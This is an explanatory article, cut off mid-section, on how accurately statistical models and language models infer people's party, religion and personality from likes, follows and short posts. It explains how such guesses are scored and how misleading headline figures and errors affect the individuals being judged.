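# Inferring people's beliefs and character from likes, follows and short texts: how reliable AI systems are, and what their errors do

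## What thin signals are and how guesses from them are scored

Profiling means using data about a person to evaluate or predict their traits or behaviour. Much of that data comes from digital footprints, the records people leave online, such as the pages they like, the accounts they follow and the things they write. Researchers have predicted politics, religion and personality from these records for well over a decade, at first with statistical models trained for the purpose. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, removed most of that work, since anyone can now give a chatbot a stranger's profile and ask what the person believes. Such guesses are now used in decisions about visas, jobs and security clearances.

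Many of the guesses rest on thin signals. A thin signal is a small piece of behaviour, such as a like, a follow or a short post, from which others infer a belief that the person was not trying to state. A profile that declares its owner an "ardent supporter" of a party leader is not a thin signal. *Is change the only constant?* (2019), a study of Twitter profiles around India's 2019 general election, found that users often display their politics this openly. It is harder to infer the beliefs of people who have not declared them.

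A hypothetical Twitter user in 2019 follows US President Donald Trump, the coffee chain Starbucks and the basketball player LeBron James, and has posted twice. One post, written on the evening of a budget vote, reads "Another triumph for our brilliant senators." The other repeats a newspaper headline about border policy without comment. A stranger who sees only this might guess which party the user supports, what they think about immigration, whether they plan to join a protest, or whether they are trustworthy.

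### Four targets of inference

Party is the easiest of these to guess and to check. In the United States there are two main answers, many people will name theirs if asked, and some states record it when voters register. These statements and records serve as ground truth, the answer a guess is scored against. Where ground truth is missing, researchers use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what they want to know. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used both. On the site Debate.org, 3,511 users had stated their party. Reddit users don't state theirs, so the researchers labelled them Republican or Democrat according to which of two partisan forums received their comments well. Five human readers then judged samples of the Reddit comments. On average they agreed with the labels 85% of the time, and their majority vote agreed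 92% of the time. Some correct guesses about Reddit users may therefore be scored as wrong because the label is wrong.

A guess about someone's opinion on an issue is harder to score than a guess about their party. Members of the same party disagree with each other, so party membership can't show whether a guess about someone's view on immigration is right. Ground truth has to come from asking the person, and their answer can change with the wording of the question or the week's news.

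A guess about what someone intends to do can be checked only later, if at all. The person may not have a plan yet, or may drop it. Acting on the guess can also make it impossible to check. For example, if a consulate refuses a visa because an officer expects the applicant to join a protest, nobody will learn whether the applicant would have joined.

Character cannot be measured directly, so psychologists treat personality traits as latent and estimate them from questionnaires, which are noisy. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) reports that the same people's scores for Openness, roughly a taste for new ideas and experiences, had a correlation of only 0.50 between two occasions, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A verdict such as "trustworthy" is even harder to check, because people who know the user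 well may disagree about it and no record can settle the disagreement.

### Why thin signals carry information

Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties with each other. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviewed the evidence and found homophily in marriage, friendship, work and many other relationships. Race and ethnicity create the strongest divides, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender, in roughly that order. Choice is only part of the reason, because teachers meet other teachers at work, and people in the same town share its shops and local teams. People who know each other also copy each other. In this way, tastes with no political content come to track politics. *Co-Following on Twitter* (2014) found that following Starbucks was associated with following the Democrats rather than the Republicans.

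Following a politician is a more direct clue. In a survey of six countries, the Reuters Institute's *Following Politicians in Social Media* found that only 7% of right-wing social media users followed a left-wing politician and 8% of left-wing users followed a right-wing one. Researchers use this pattern to estimate users' politics, placing people who follow many of the same politicians close together on a map. *A political cartography of news sharing* (2025), which uses this method, cites earlier American work in which such estimates agreed very well with voter registrations and campaign donations.

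Those estimates, however, draw on more than one or two follows. *Understanding Political Polarization via Jointly Modeling Users, Connections and Multimodal Contents* (2022) scored only users who followed at least five accounts of known leaning. It also left out prominent politicians, because people may follow them just because they are famous. *Co-Following on Twitter* found that predictions kept improving as users followed more accounts, with the gains slowing at around 43. By these standards, the invented user has given a stranger almost no evidence. Trump is the kind of account the 2022 paper excluded. Following James is also hard to interpret. He endorsed Hillary Clinton in 2016, and in *When Follow is Just One Click Away* (2017) his followers were more likely than other users to follow Clinton but less likely to follow Democrats.

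### Why they mislead

People may follow a politician without supporting them. Journalists, who follow politicians for work, stand out among candidates' followers in *When Follow is Just One Click Away*. When the Reuters Institute asked people why they followed politicians, 46% said they liked the politician or party, and 48% said they preferred to hear from politicians directly rather than through others, a reason a critic might give as readily as a supporter. A follow also stays in place until the user removes it, so it may reflect an interest the user lost years ago.

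People can also engage with views and politicians they dislike. The Freeman School of Business' *Rage clicks* describes research in which more than 500,000 Americans who saw political posts on Facebook were far more likely to react to or comment on those that contradicted their views. Puschmann et al. (2025), in *How affect shapes online information seeking about political actors*, combined the browsing records of 1,863 Germans with survey answers and found that both sympathy and antipathy towards a politician predicted searching for that politician. Neither result is about follows, and people probably follow their opponents less often than they argue with them. But a system that counts any engagement as support will misclassify many critics as supporters.

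Likes are also ambiguous, because people click for different reasons. In *What's in a Like?*, Levordashka, Utz and Ambros (2021) showed people posts they had recently liked and asked why they had liked each one. Lee, Hansen and Lee (2016), in *What makes us click "like" on Facebook?*, found that the main motives were enjoyment and personal relationships. Interviews with daily Facebook users in the United States and Ecuador, reported in *An Investigation Into Facebook "Liking" Behavior*, added social obligation and the wish to make an impression. Somebody who likes a cousin's post about a rally may do so because of the cousin rather than the rally. An observer also learns little from the absence of a like. In an eye-tracking study of 42 people, Ellison, Triệu and colleagues found that users looked at posts they did not click for as long as at posts they did.

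Short posts can mislead even though they contain words, because the words may be ironic or somebody else's. A stranger would need more context to tell whether "Another triumph for our brilliant senators" is praise or mockery, and a user who shares a headline is repeating a newspaper's words. Some users try to prevent misreadings of what they share. The owner of one Indian profile in *Is change the only constant?* wrote "RTs Not Endorsement", meaning that reposting a message does not imply agreement with it. The owner also boasted of being followed by the prime minister, Narendra Modi, which is a much better clue to their views than any repost.

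### Scoring a guess

Counting users shows how much such a signal is worth. The Pew Research Center's *About one-in-five adult Twitter users in the U.S. follow Trump* provides the figures for the first item in the invented profile. It covers a representative sample of 2,388 American adults with public accounts. Of these users, 19% followed Trump, and 54% of those followers approved of the way he was doing his job, compared with 24% of the other users. For 1,000 users, those percentages work out as follows.

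| | Approves | Does not approve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Trump | 103 | 87 | 190 |
| Does not follow Trump | 194 | 616 | 810 |
| Total | 297 | 703 | 1,000 |

Suppose a system guesses that every follower approves and that nobody else does.

The base rate is the share of the population that has the trait, here 297 in 1,000, or 30%. The Pew Research Center's *Survey of Twitter Users with Public Accounts* (2019) gives the same figure directly.

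Accuracy is the share of all guesses that are right. The system is right about 103 followers and 616 non-followers, so its accuracy is 72%. A system that ignored the data and guessed that nobody approves would be right 70% of the time, only two percentage points less.

A false positive is a person the system flags as having a trait they do not have. Here, the false positives are the 87 followers who do not approve. Precision is the share of flagged people who do have the trait, and it is often the number that matters to the person being judged. Here it is 103 of 190, or 54%, so a flagged person is only slightly more likely than not to have the trait.

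The F1 score combines precision with recall, the share of true cases that the system finds. Recall here is 35% (103 of 297), because most approvers did not follow Trump. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which gives 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Studies that sort people into two groups often calculate F1 for each group and average the two, which is called macro F1. F1 for non-approvers is 0.81, so macro F1 is 0.62. With two groups of equal size, random guessing would give a macro F1 of about 0.5.

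Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. The correlation between following Trump and approving of him is 0.26.

AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. In random pairs of one approver and one non-approver, only the approver follows Trump in about 30% of pairs, only the non-approver does in 8%, and both or neither do in the remaining 62%. Ranking people by whether they follow Trump is therefore right in the 30% and, by guessing, in half of the 62%, which gives an AUC of 0.61.

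One rule applied to one set of people has now produced 72%, 54%, 0.42, 0.26 and 0.61, depending on the measure. Published studies use all these kinds of measure, so readers often can't compare two results without first converting them to the same measure. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, a systematic review of 327 papers, recorded accuracy, AUC, F1, precision and recall because different papers reported different ones.

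### Why an AUC of 0.85 is not "85% right"

AUC causes the most confusion because it looks like a percentage of people. The best-known example is the 2013 Facebook study by Kosinski and colleagues. Its abstract reports that the model told Democrats from Republicans "in 85% of cases", but the full text explains that the figure is an AUC. This means that, given one Democrat and one Republican, the model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. Someone judging a single stranger has no second person from the other party to compare them with.

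We can convert an AUC into the share of people classified correctly if we assume that the two groups are equally large and that the model's scores form a bell-shaped (normal) curve in each, with the same spread. Let *d* be the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. If we draw one person at random from each group, the gap between their scores averages *d* and has a standard deviation of √2, so AUC = Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the share of a bell curve lying below a given point. For an AUC of 0.85, *d* is 1.466, as listed in the conversion table in *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d* (Salgado, 2018). The best rule for classifying people one at a time is to draw a line halfway between the averages. Each group's average lies *d*/2 from that line, so the share of people on the correct side is Φ(*d*/2), a formula set out in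 *Measuring Sex Differences and Similarities* (Del Giudice, 2022). Here that share is Φ(0.733), or about 77%.

So the model guesses correctly for about 77% of individuals. This figure is approximate because real scores are seldom perfectly bell-shaped. Del Giudice puts the difference in height between men and women at 1.63 standard deviations, a little more than the gap here. By the same formula, a person who guessed strangers' sex from height alone would be right about 79% of the time.

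AUC does not change with the base rate, as *The ROC area under the curve (or mean ridit) as an effect-size* notes, but other measures do. In Salgado's table, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to a correlation of 0.59 when the groups are equal in size and 0.40 when one of them is a tenth of the total. Precision also falls when the trait is rare, as it usually is in security screening.

### Errors of the model and limits of the signal

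A wrong guess can come from model error or from a signal limit. Model error means the model misread evidence that a better model would read correctly, for instance by taking an obvious joke literally. A signal limit means the evidence does not contain the answer, so a better model would not help. Suppose two users have identical accounts, with the same follows and posts, but only one approves of the president. Any answer a model gives based on those accounts will be wrong about one of them.

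The Pew figures show one such limit. If the only thing known about people is whether they follow Trump, the best possible guess is "approves" for followers and "does not approve" for everyone else. This rule, scored above, is wrong about 281 people in 1,000. No AI system, however capable, could do better from that single fact, though it could with more facts.

Model error can rarely be separated so cleanly from a lack of evidence in real texts, but Lee and colleagues come close. They gave the same Reddit texts to two language models from 2024, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's larger GPT-4o. Judging one text at a time, Llama reached an F1 score of 0.53 and GPT-4o reached 0.62, so at least part of the smaller model's failure was model error. The researchers then gave GPT-4o more evidence about each person by combining its most confident judgements across each user's non-political texts,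 and its score rose from 0.61 to 0.80.

Both models also did worse on the same topics. They inferred people's politics fairly well from text about religion, but much less well from text about films, fashion and music. Across topics, the two models' scores correlated at 0.76 on Debate.org and 0.84 on Reddit. Lee and colleagues conclude that the differences come from the topics themselves. That is plausible, but two models trained on similar text could miss the same clues, and newer models may find some of those clues in text about films.

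An estimate for a group can be accurate even when many of the guesses about its members are wrong. Trump's followers were more than twice as likely as other users to approve of him, which a campaign could rely on when deciding where to advertise, but nearly half of them did not approve. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) works at the level of groups. It treats language models as containing a map from demographic traits to likely votes and checks that map by reconstructing elections. In such a test, mistakes about individuals can cancel out. If 60 of a village's 100 voters chose one of two parties and a model assigns that party exactly 60 votes, the total is correct, but the model may have assigned as many as 80 of the 100 people to the wrong party.

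## Studies that predict traits from likes and follows

Kosinski and colleagues made their 2013 predictions from Facebook Likes, which people click to show they enjoy or support a page about a product, musician, sports team or almost anything else. Many later researchers copied their method or reused their data, so the original team's choices about whom to include and how to score predictions have shaped much of the evidence since.

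### From Likes to a prediction

The data came from myPersonality, a Facebook application where people took personality tests and could agree to share their profiles with researchers. The study used data from 58,466 American volunteers, who had a mean of 170 Likes each and a median of 68.

The researchers first arranged the data in a table, or matrix, with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell contains 1 if the person had liked the page and 0 if not. About ten million of the more than three billion cells contain 1, so about 99.7% of the table is zeros.

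The researchers then compressed the table with singular value decomposition (SVD), a technique that finds combinations of Likes that tend to go together and gives each person a score on every combination. SVD factors the table X into the product UΣVᵀ. Each row of U holds one person's scores, each column of V lists how much every Like contributes to one combination, and Σ holds the combinations' weights. By keeping only the 100 combinations with the largest weights, the researchers reduced the table from 55,814 columns to 100. People who like country singers and motorcycles might, for example, score high on one combination. Nobody has to specify the combinations in advance, and they need not have an obvious meaning.

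Regression then predicts the traits from the scores. For a number such as age, the prediction is α + β₁C₁ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀, where the C's are a person's scores. A computer fits α and the β's to data from people whose ages are known. For a trait with two values, such as party, logistic regression turns a similar sum, *s*, into the probability of one of the values, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A sum of 0 gives 50%, and a sum of 2 gives 88%.

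A model with 100 adjustable weights can fit chance patterns in its data as well as real ones. To guard against this, the researchers used ten-fold cross-validation. They split the volunteers into ten parts and predicted the traits of people in each part with a regression fitted on the other nine, so no one's own answer was used to fit the model that predicted it. This kind of regression requires known answers for many people, whereas a language model can guess without any such training data.

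### Results by trait

Kosinski and colleagues reported AUCs for traits with two values, and the table below lists the main ones. The third and fourth columns are calculated from the published figures. The third uses the earlier conversion to turn each AUC into the share of people classified correctly when the two groups are the same size. The fourth gives the share of volunteers someone would classify correctly by ignoring their Likes and guessing the most common answer for everyone.

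| Trait | AUC | Right, with equal groups | Right, giving everyone the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American or Caucasian American | 0.95 | 88% | 84% |
| Male or female | 0.93 | 85% | 62% |
| Sexual orientation, men | 0.88 | 80% | 96% |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 | 77% | 65% |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 | 74% | 90% |
| Sexual orientation, women | 0.75 | 68% | 98% |
| Parents together until the person was 21 | 0.60 | 57% | 56% |

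The last two columns describe different mixes of people, so the fairest comparison adjusts the model's cut-off to the mix among the volunteers. The model would then classify 79% of people correctly by party, 14 percentage points more than if it called everyone liberal. For religion, it would classify 91% correctly, less than one point more than if it called everyone Christian. A model with an AUC of 0.82 can therefore be barely more accurate than always guessing the larger group when that group is much larger than the other.

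Press coverage lost this distinction from the start. The University of Cambridge wrote in its press release that the models were "88% accurate for determining male sexuality" and 85% accurate in telling Republicans from Democrats, but both figures are AUCs. Among the volunteers, 4.3% of the men said they were interested only in men. Suppose somebody applies the model to 1,000 such men and sets the cut-off halfway between the two groups' average scores. If the scores are bell-shaped, the model will correctly flag 34 of the 43 gay men and wrongly flag 194 of the 957 others, so 85% of the men it flags will be heterosexual. A stricter cut-off would wrongly flag fewer men but miss more of the 43.

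Researchers have made the same slip about their own work. Kitchener, Anantharama and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints*, applied the 2013 method to Reddit, using the discussion forums people posted in instead of Likes. Their abstract gives an accuracy of "up to 90.63%" for telling economic left from right, but in their results that number is an AUC, and the share of users classified correctly is 82.38%. (The conversion used in the table above turns their AUC into 82.4%, so it works well here.)

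The Likes behind these predictions often had little obvious connection to the trait. "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Fewer than 5% of the users whom Kosinski and colleagues labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so most of the evidence came from weaker clues such as "Britney Spears". The party result is harder to interpret because, as Kitchener and colleagues point out, the 2013 study kept Likes for openly political pages. Liking "Barack Obama" comes close to stating a party preference, and the AUC of 0.85 doesn't show how much of the model's success came from such Likes.

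### Who volunteered and whose politics counted

The volunteers were about 26 years old on average, and 62% were women. They had also sought out a personality test on Facebook, which most people never do.

Only 9,752 of them, or 17%, had a usable political label, taken from the "political views" field of their Facebook profiles. The researchers recorded it as "Liberal" or "Conservative" but described the result as one about Democrats and Republicans, which are not quite the same groups. The political test excluded everyone who left the field empty or gave an answer that fitted neither side, so it shows how well Likes separate people who had publicly picked one of two sides. A model trained this way can give only two answers, so it will assign a moderate, or someone with no interest in politics, to one of the two parties.

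Predicting religion has the same problem. The researchers compared 18,833 Christians and Muslims, and a model that can output only those two labels would have to classify a Hindu or an atheist as Christian or Muslim.

### Personality

Personality was much harder to predict than party or gender. Most of this research uses the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (the tendency to worry and feel distress). In the 2013 study, the correlation between predicted scores and questionnaire scores was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and about 0.3 for the other three. Satisfaction with life had the lowest correlation, at 0.17.

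Kosinski and colleagues nonetheless described a person's Likes as roughly as informative about openness as the personality test itself, because the predictions correlated with test scores at 0.43 and two sittings of the test correlated at 0.50. The comparison is fair, but the figures are close as much because the test was weak, with only 20 questions for all five traits, as because the Likes were informative. For the other four traits, the predictions' correlations were only about half as high as those between two sittings of the test.

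Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, compared a model with people who knew the volunteers. The 86,220 volunteers were myPersonality users who had completed a 100-question test, and some of their Facebook friends and relatives were invited to describe them on a ten-question version. The model's predictions from Likes correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, and the friends' descriptions correlated at 0.49. In a press release, the University of Cambridge reported that the model needed ten Likes to do better than a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or flatmate, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse. The median volunteer in the 2013 study had 68 Likes, which would have been just too few for the model to beat a friend or flatmate.

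The gap between the model and friends is smaller than the headlines suggested. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with people's questionnaire scores, and the friends' ratings had a correlation of 0.49. If scores are bell-shaped, the model can say correctly whether someone is above or below average about 69% of the time, and friends can do so about 66% of the time. The comparison also favoured the model, because the researchers had trained it to reproduce people's questionnaire answers and then scored both sides against those answers. The friends had no such training, and if they saw a trait that the person did not admit to, the scoring counted it as an error. However, this can't fully explain the model's advantage, because Youyou and colleagues also found that its ratings were better than the friends' at predicting outcomes such as substance use and physical health.

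Computers compare less well with people when results are pooled across many studies. Across 30 samples, people's ratings of others correlated with those others' self-descriptions at between 0.38 and 0.57, depending on the trait, while computer predictions averaged 0.30 across 42 studies. In general, people still seem to do at least as well as models, though a model with several hundred Likes may be more accurate than a casual acquaintance.

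Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies, found similar accuracy in predicting personality. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion, but it included both predictive models and studies that only correlated one kind of online activity with one trait. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020) included only predictive models based on Facebook data and found an average correlation of 0.34 across 23 studies. Both found that accuracy improved when researchers combined several kinds of data or added facts such as age and gender.

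Seventeen of the 23 studies drew on myPersonality data, so the studies are not fully independent, and most of the evidence concerns users of a single application. Two small studies in the set reported correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, but neither tested its model on people outside the data used to build it. For the study comparing computers with friends, Marengo and Montag list correlations of 0.38 to 0.51, depending on the trait, in a sample of 1,919 people. These are lower than the figures in the study's abstract.

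### What a correlation of 0.34 means for one person

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. At a correlation of 0.34, predictions from Facebook account for about 12% of the variation in people's scores. Their typical error is √(1 − 0.34²), or 94%, of the error from guessing the average for everybody.

Suppose a model places a job applicant one standard deviation above average for extraversion, higher than about 84% of people. If scores follow a bell curve, the best estimate of the applicant's real score is only 0.34 standard deviations above average, higher than about 63% of people. There is roughly a two-thirds chance that the real score lies between the 27th and 90th percentiles, and a 36% chance that the applicant is less extraverted than average.

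The same correlation can be useful to someone who deals with large groups. The chance of guessing correctly which side of the average a person falls on is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation. A correlation of 0.34 gives 61%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. An advertiser who shows a message to 1,000 people whom the model rates as extraverted will reach about 610 who are more extraverted than average, instead of 500, and loses little on the other 390. An employer who rejects one applicant can't average out the errors over many people. Marengo and Montag judged the predictions unfit for assessing individuals but possibly informative about groups.

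Part of the remaining error comes from the questionnaires, whose scores are not fully consistent, so no model can match them perfectly. Better models and larger data sets may remove some of the rest. But Azucar and colleagues note that the correlations they found already match the usual upper limit for predicting personality from behaviour, so better models may not improve much on these results with the same kind of data.

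### One relevant Like

Collecting more Likes is one way to make up for how little information each one carries. In the 2013 study, Kosinski and colleagues tested this on 500 people with at least 300 Likes each, giving the model random selections of different sizes. The model predicted better with one random Like than with none, and each further Like helped less than the one before.

Kristensen, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2017) used more relevant Likes, those given to posts by Danish parties and politicians over two years. They surveyed 3,050 people in Denmark about how they would vote and asked them to share their Facebook identity, which 1,216 did. Of these, 659 had liked at least one of the political posts and said they intended to vote for one of the nine parties in parliament.

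The simplest model used only the party behind the political post each person had liked most recently, and it predicted the right party for 43.9% of people. A model built on 19 survey variables, covering background, political values and opinions on current issues, was right for 35.8%. Using each person's full history of political Likes raised accuracy to 60.9%. Adding the survey answers to that history raised it to 62.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

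Kristensen and colleagues concluded that one selective Like can reveal as much as hundreds of varied ones. They based this on a single Like separating left from right with an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.85 in the 2013 study. The comparison is loose, as they partly acknowledge, because the two studies covered different countries and predicted different things. Also, 0.80 is lower than 0.85, and most of the American volunteers did not have hundreds of Likes.

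Kitchener and colleagues removed the most popular political forums from their Reddit data and tested how many of the remaining forums a model needed to tell left-wing users from right-wing ones. Ten forums per person were not enough, but with about 80, the model was right for 80% of users. The Danish model reached 81.3% on the same question from a single political Like. These figures also come from different populations, but the difference between one clue and 80 is large enough to suggest that the relevance of the clues often matters more than their number.

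Facebook data from Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, give more direct support, because the comparison used the same number of pages for each topic. Among more than 6,500 users in 2018, Likes for 100 political pages predicted left–right position better than Likes for 100 pages of any other kind. Pages for civil society groups and news media came close behind, while those about films, sport and travel were the least informative. Combined, Likes for non-political pages still predicted ideology better than survey answers about age, gender, education, media habits and interest in the news. People in the centre were harder to place than those on the left or right.

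Many people have no relevant Likes. The Danish researchers estimated that only 1.3 million people, 23% of the population, had liked at least one political post in two years. Accuracy also rose as the researchers narrowed the group further. Among the 468 people with at least seven political Likes, the model named the right party for 70.8%. For the 153 who had also given at least 80% of those Likes to a single party, simply naming the party they had liked most was right more than 90% of the time. The method thus works best on people whose politics an attentive stranger could already see, and it cannot be used for people who have never liked a political post.

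### Estimating ideology from follows

Follows can be scored similarly, by counting how many accounts a person follows on each side. But this gives a famous president and an obscure senator the same weight, and someone must first decide which side each account is on. Barberá's model in *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together* (2015) avoids both problems.

The model assumes that people prefer to follow politicians whose views are close to their own. Ecormier-Nocca and Sauger, who summarise the reasoning, give two costs of following a politician one disagrees with: the messages can be unpleasant to read, and they use up limited attention. Barberá places every user and every politician on one left–right line. If user *i* stands at position θᵢ and politician *j* at φⱼ, the probability that *i* follows *j* is

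P = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), with s = αⱼ + βᵢ − γ(θᵢ − φⱼ)².

Here αⱼ is the politician's popularity, βᵢ is the user's interest in politics, and γ is how strongly distance discourages following. For a user at 0.5, slightly right of centre, and two equally popular politicians at 1 and −1, the squared distances are 0.25 and 2.25. If γ is 1, the user's odds of following the nearer politician are e² (about seven) times the odds of following the other.

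The only data are who follows whom, and the method estimates the positions of politicians and users that could plausibly have produced that pattern. Politicians who share many followers end up close together, as do users who follow similar politicians. The popularity term accounts for fame, so a follow moves the estimate less if the politician attracts followers from all sides. Users don't have to state their party, which made the method practical on a large scale. Barberá applied it to about 300,000 users in the United States and to large samples in five European countries.

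Each of the model's assumptions can fail for an individual. A journalist who follows politicians of every party for work will appear to be a moderate. A campaigner who follows opponents to answer them will appear too close to their position. The model also reduces politics to a single line, so someone who is left-wing on the economy and conservative on abortion can look the same as someone who is moderate on both. It also needs political follows. The invented user has only one, and for a user with none the model has no evidence of position. Apart from the use of a single line, these problems come from the limited information in follows rather than from errors in the model.

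### Testing only on outspoken partisans

To test predictions of political views, researchers need users whose politics they already know. The easiest to find are those who name a party in their profile or post partisan slogans. These users are also likely to write about politics often and follow many politicians, so they leave unusually clear signals. A test made up of such users measures performance on the easiest cases.

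Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, collected three different sets of Twitter users and concluded that earlier papers had reported accuracies nearly 30% higher than one could expect among general users. They called the earlier methods sound and attributed the inflated accuracies to how researchers had chosen the people they tested them on.

Suppose a model is right about 90% of outspoken users and 60% of everyone else, and that one user in five is outspoken. A researcher who tests only outspoken users will report an accuracy of 90%, but accuracy across all users is 66%. An agency that screens ordinary people will see an accuracy much closer to 66%.

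Some of the shortfall may arise because a model trained only on partisans misclassifies people who write differently, and training it on a broader group could help. The rest arises because people who seldom mention politics leave less evidence for any model to use. To improve the training data, Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, asked Twitter users to place themselves on a seven-point political scale, so that the test would include moderates and neutral users. They found that the groups also differed in how much they used political words, and they improved their predictions by taking the relationships between the groups into account.

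The Reddit study shows most clearly how including centrists affects accuracy. Kitchener and colleagues took their labels from a forum for political jokes, where users display their position on a two-dimensional chart of economic and social views. The model reached 82% accuracy after they removed everyone in the economic centre, about 35% of the users in the data. When they put those people back and asked the model to choose between left, centre and right, accuracy fell to 58%. Guessing the most common answer for everyone would have scored 56% without the centrists and 37% with them, so the model's lead over a simple guess shrank from 26 percentage points to 21.

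Kitchener and colleagues defend the first test by arguing that many self-described centrists may not be centrists. When they plotted users by their scores on the SVD combinations, users on the left and right formed visible clusters, while self-described centrists were scattered across the plot. They may be right, but a real screening tool would still have to classify these people.

Their results also suggest how much of the error a better model could remove. With centrists excluded, accuracy on the same data ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the statistical method. Giving the model the text of people's comments as well as their forums barely changed the best result. With centrists included, four versions of logistic regression all scored between 57% and 58%, and adding the text again made no difference. Newer language models might extract more from the comments than these methods did, but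 on this evidence the forums themselves contain little more information about who is in the centre.

Even these figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because people who post political jokes under a political label care more about politics than most. Accuracy also depended on the question. On social issues, the model classified 82% of users correctly as authoritarian or libertarian after the researchers had excluded those in the centre, but calling everyone a libertarian would have been correct for 79%. When the model had to choose among all nine positions on the chart, it classified 35% correctly.

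## Tests of language models that read posts and profiles

A general language model can guess traits without the labelled examples that predictions from Likes require, which researchers call zero-shot inference. It uses associations it learned from training on large amounts of other text.

Zero-shot inference takes much less work than training a classifier, but it is not always more accurate. Lee and colleagues trained ten conventional classifiers on their Debate.org and Reddit data. On single non-political texts from Debate.org, the best classifier had a macro F1 score of 0.612, while GPT-4o, with no training for the task, scored 0.619, a difference that was not statistically significant. On Reddit, the best classifier scored 0.579 and GPT-4o scored 0.606. GPT-4o gained a clearer lead only when the researchers combined several texts by the same user.

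### Guessing party from conversations

The data covered 3,511 Debate.org users and 1,992 Reddit users. Each text was longer than a typical post. A Debate.org text contained everything a user had argued in one debate. For Reddit, the researchers took up to 100 recent comments by each user and joined those posted in the same forum. For each text, the model had to answer "Republican" or "Democratic" and rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

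GPT-4o's macro F1 scores were as follows. Those for users count only the texts where the model was most confident.

| | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text, on any topic | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| One user, from non-political texts | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| One user, from political texts | 0.750 | 0.829 |

When two groups are the same size, macro F1 is usually close to the share of correct guesses. GPT-4o therefore guessed correctly for roughly 80% of Reddit users from their non-political texts, and for about 68% of Debate.org users.

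GPT-4o scored around 0.5, no better than chance, when it gave its lowest confidence rating, and above 0.8 when it gave its highest. A system could use these ratings to decide when not to guess, but it would often have to give no answer, because most of the Reddit texts received low ratings.

The amount of text also mattered. Reddit users had an average of about 23 texts each and Debate.org users about six, which may be one reason why combining texts helped more on Reddit. When Lee and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the trained classifiers, they scored it on a fifth of the data at a time. Its score for Reddit users fell from 0.799 to 0.689, probably because it had fewer texts for each person.

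Religion was one of the more revealing topics on Debate.org. GPT-4o scored 0.742 from what users wrote about it, almost as high as from their political arguments. It scored 0.698 for science and 0.687 for health. Topics tended to be more revealing if their debates used similar language to political debates (a correlation of 0.57) or attracted many of the same people as those debates (0.63).

Individual words show a similar pattern. GPT-4o was more confident about texts that mentioned "Tesla" in car forums or "Taylor Swift" in music forums, and less confident about texts with words such as "foods" or "penny". It was also confident about texts containing "abortion" or "minimum wage". Both parties' supporters used these terms about equally often, so the model must have relied partly on what people said about the subjects.

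### How hard the test was

Everyone in the study belonged to one of two camps of almost equal size, so the test left out moderates, as the 2013 Facebook study had. If a third of the people a model reads belong to neither party, a model that must always name a party and is right about 80% of partisans will be right about only 53% of everybody. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their users were probably more willing than average to reveal their politics.

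Some of the "non-political" text was also fairly political. The researchers had GPT-4o sort Reddit's forums by topic, based on their descriptions, and counted every forum outside the "Politics" category as general. GPT-4o put climateskeptics under science, MarchAgainstNazis under society and AskLibertarians under philosophy. The researchers also collected the comments in September 2024, less than two months before a presidential election, when people may have brought up politics in more places than usual.

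Lee and colleagues partly addressed this with a stricter test on half of the users, using a classifier to remove texts that looked political. On the remaining general texts from Reddit, GPT-4o scored 0.578 for a single text and 0.722 for a user. The classifier was not very good at recognising political text, so some probably remained. Even so, the result suggests that ordinary conversation carries information about party, but less than the figure of 0.799 implies. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o and might score higher on the same texts.

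The human readers' 85% accuracy is not a fair benchmark for these scores. The readers were five of the paper's authors, and they judged 50 comments from the two partisan forums used for the Reddit labels, each shown with the title of the post it replied to. GPT-4o received nothing from those forums. People might do much worse if they had to guess a stranger's party from comments on a topic such as cars.

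Models are much better at classifying political statements. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.3 70B distinguished left-wing from right-wing statements with 98% accuracy in one collection and 84.5% in another. Those statements expressed political positions, so their meaning was enough to classify them. Guessing a person's party from a comment on another subject also requires information about how often people who write such comments support each party, and for many comments the split is close to even.

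### Starting from a username

In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3 and a version of Llama 3 only the username or web address of an account on X, formerly Twitter. All three models could browse the web and had to find the profile themselves.

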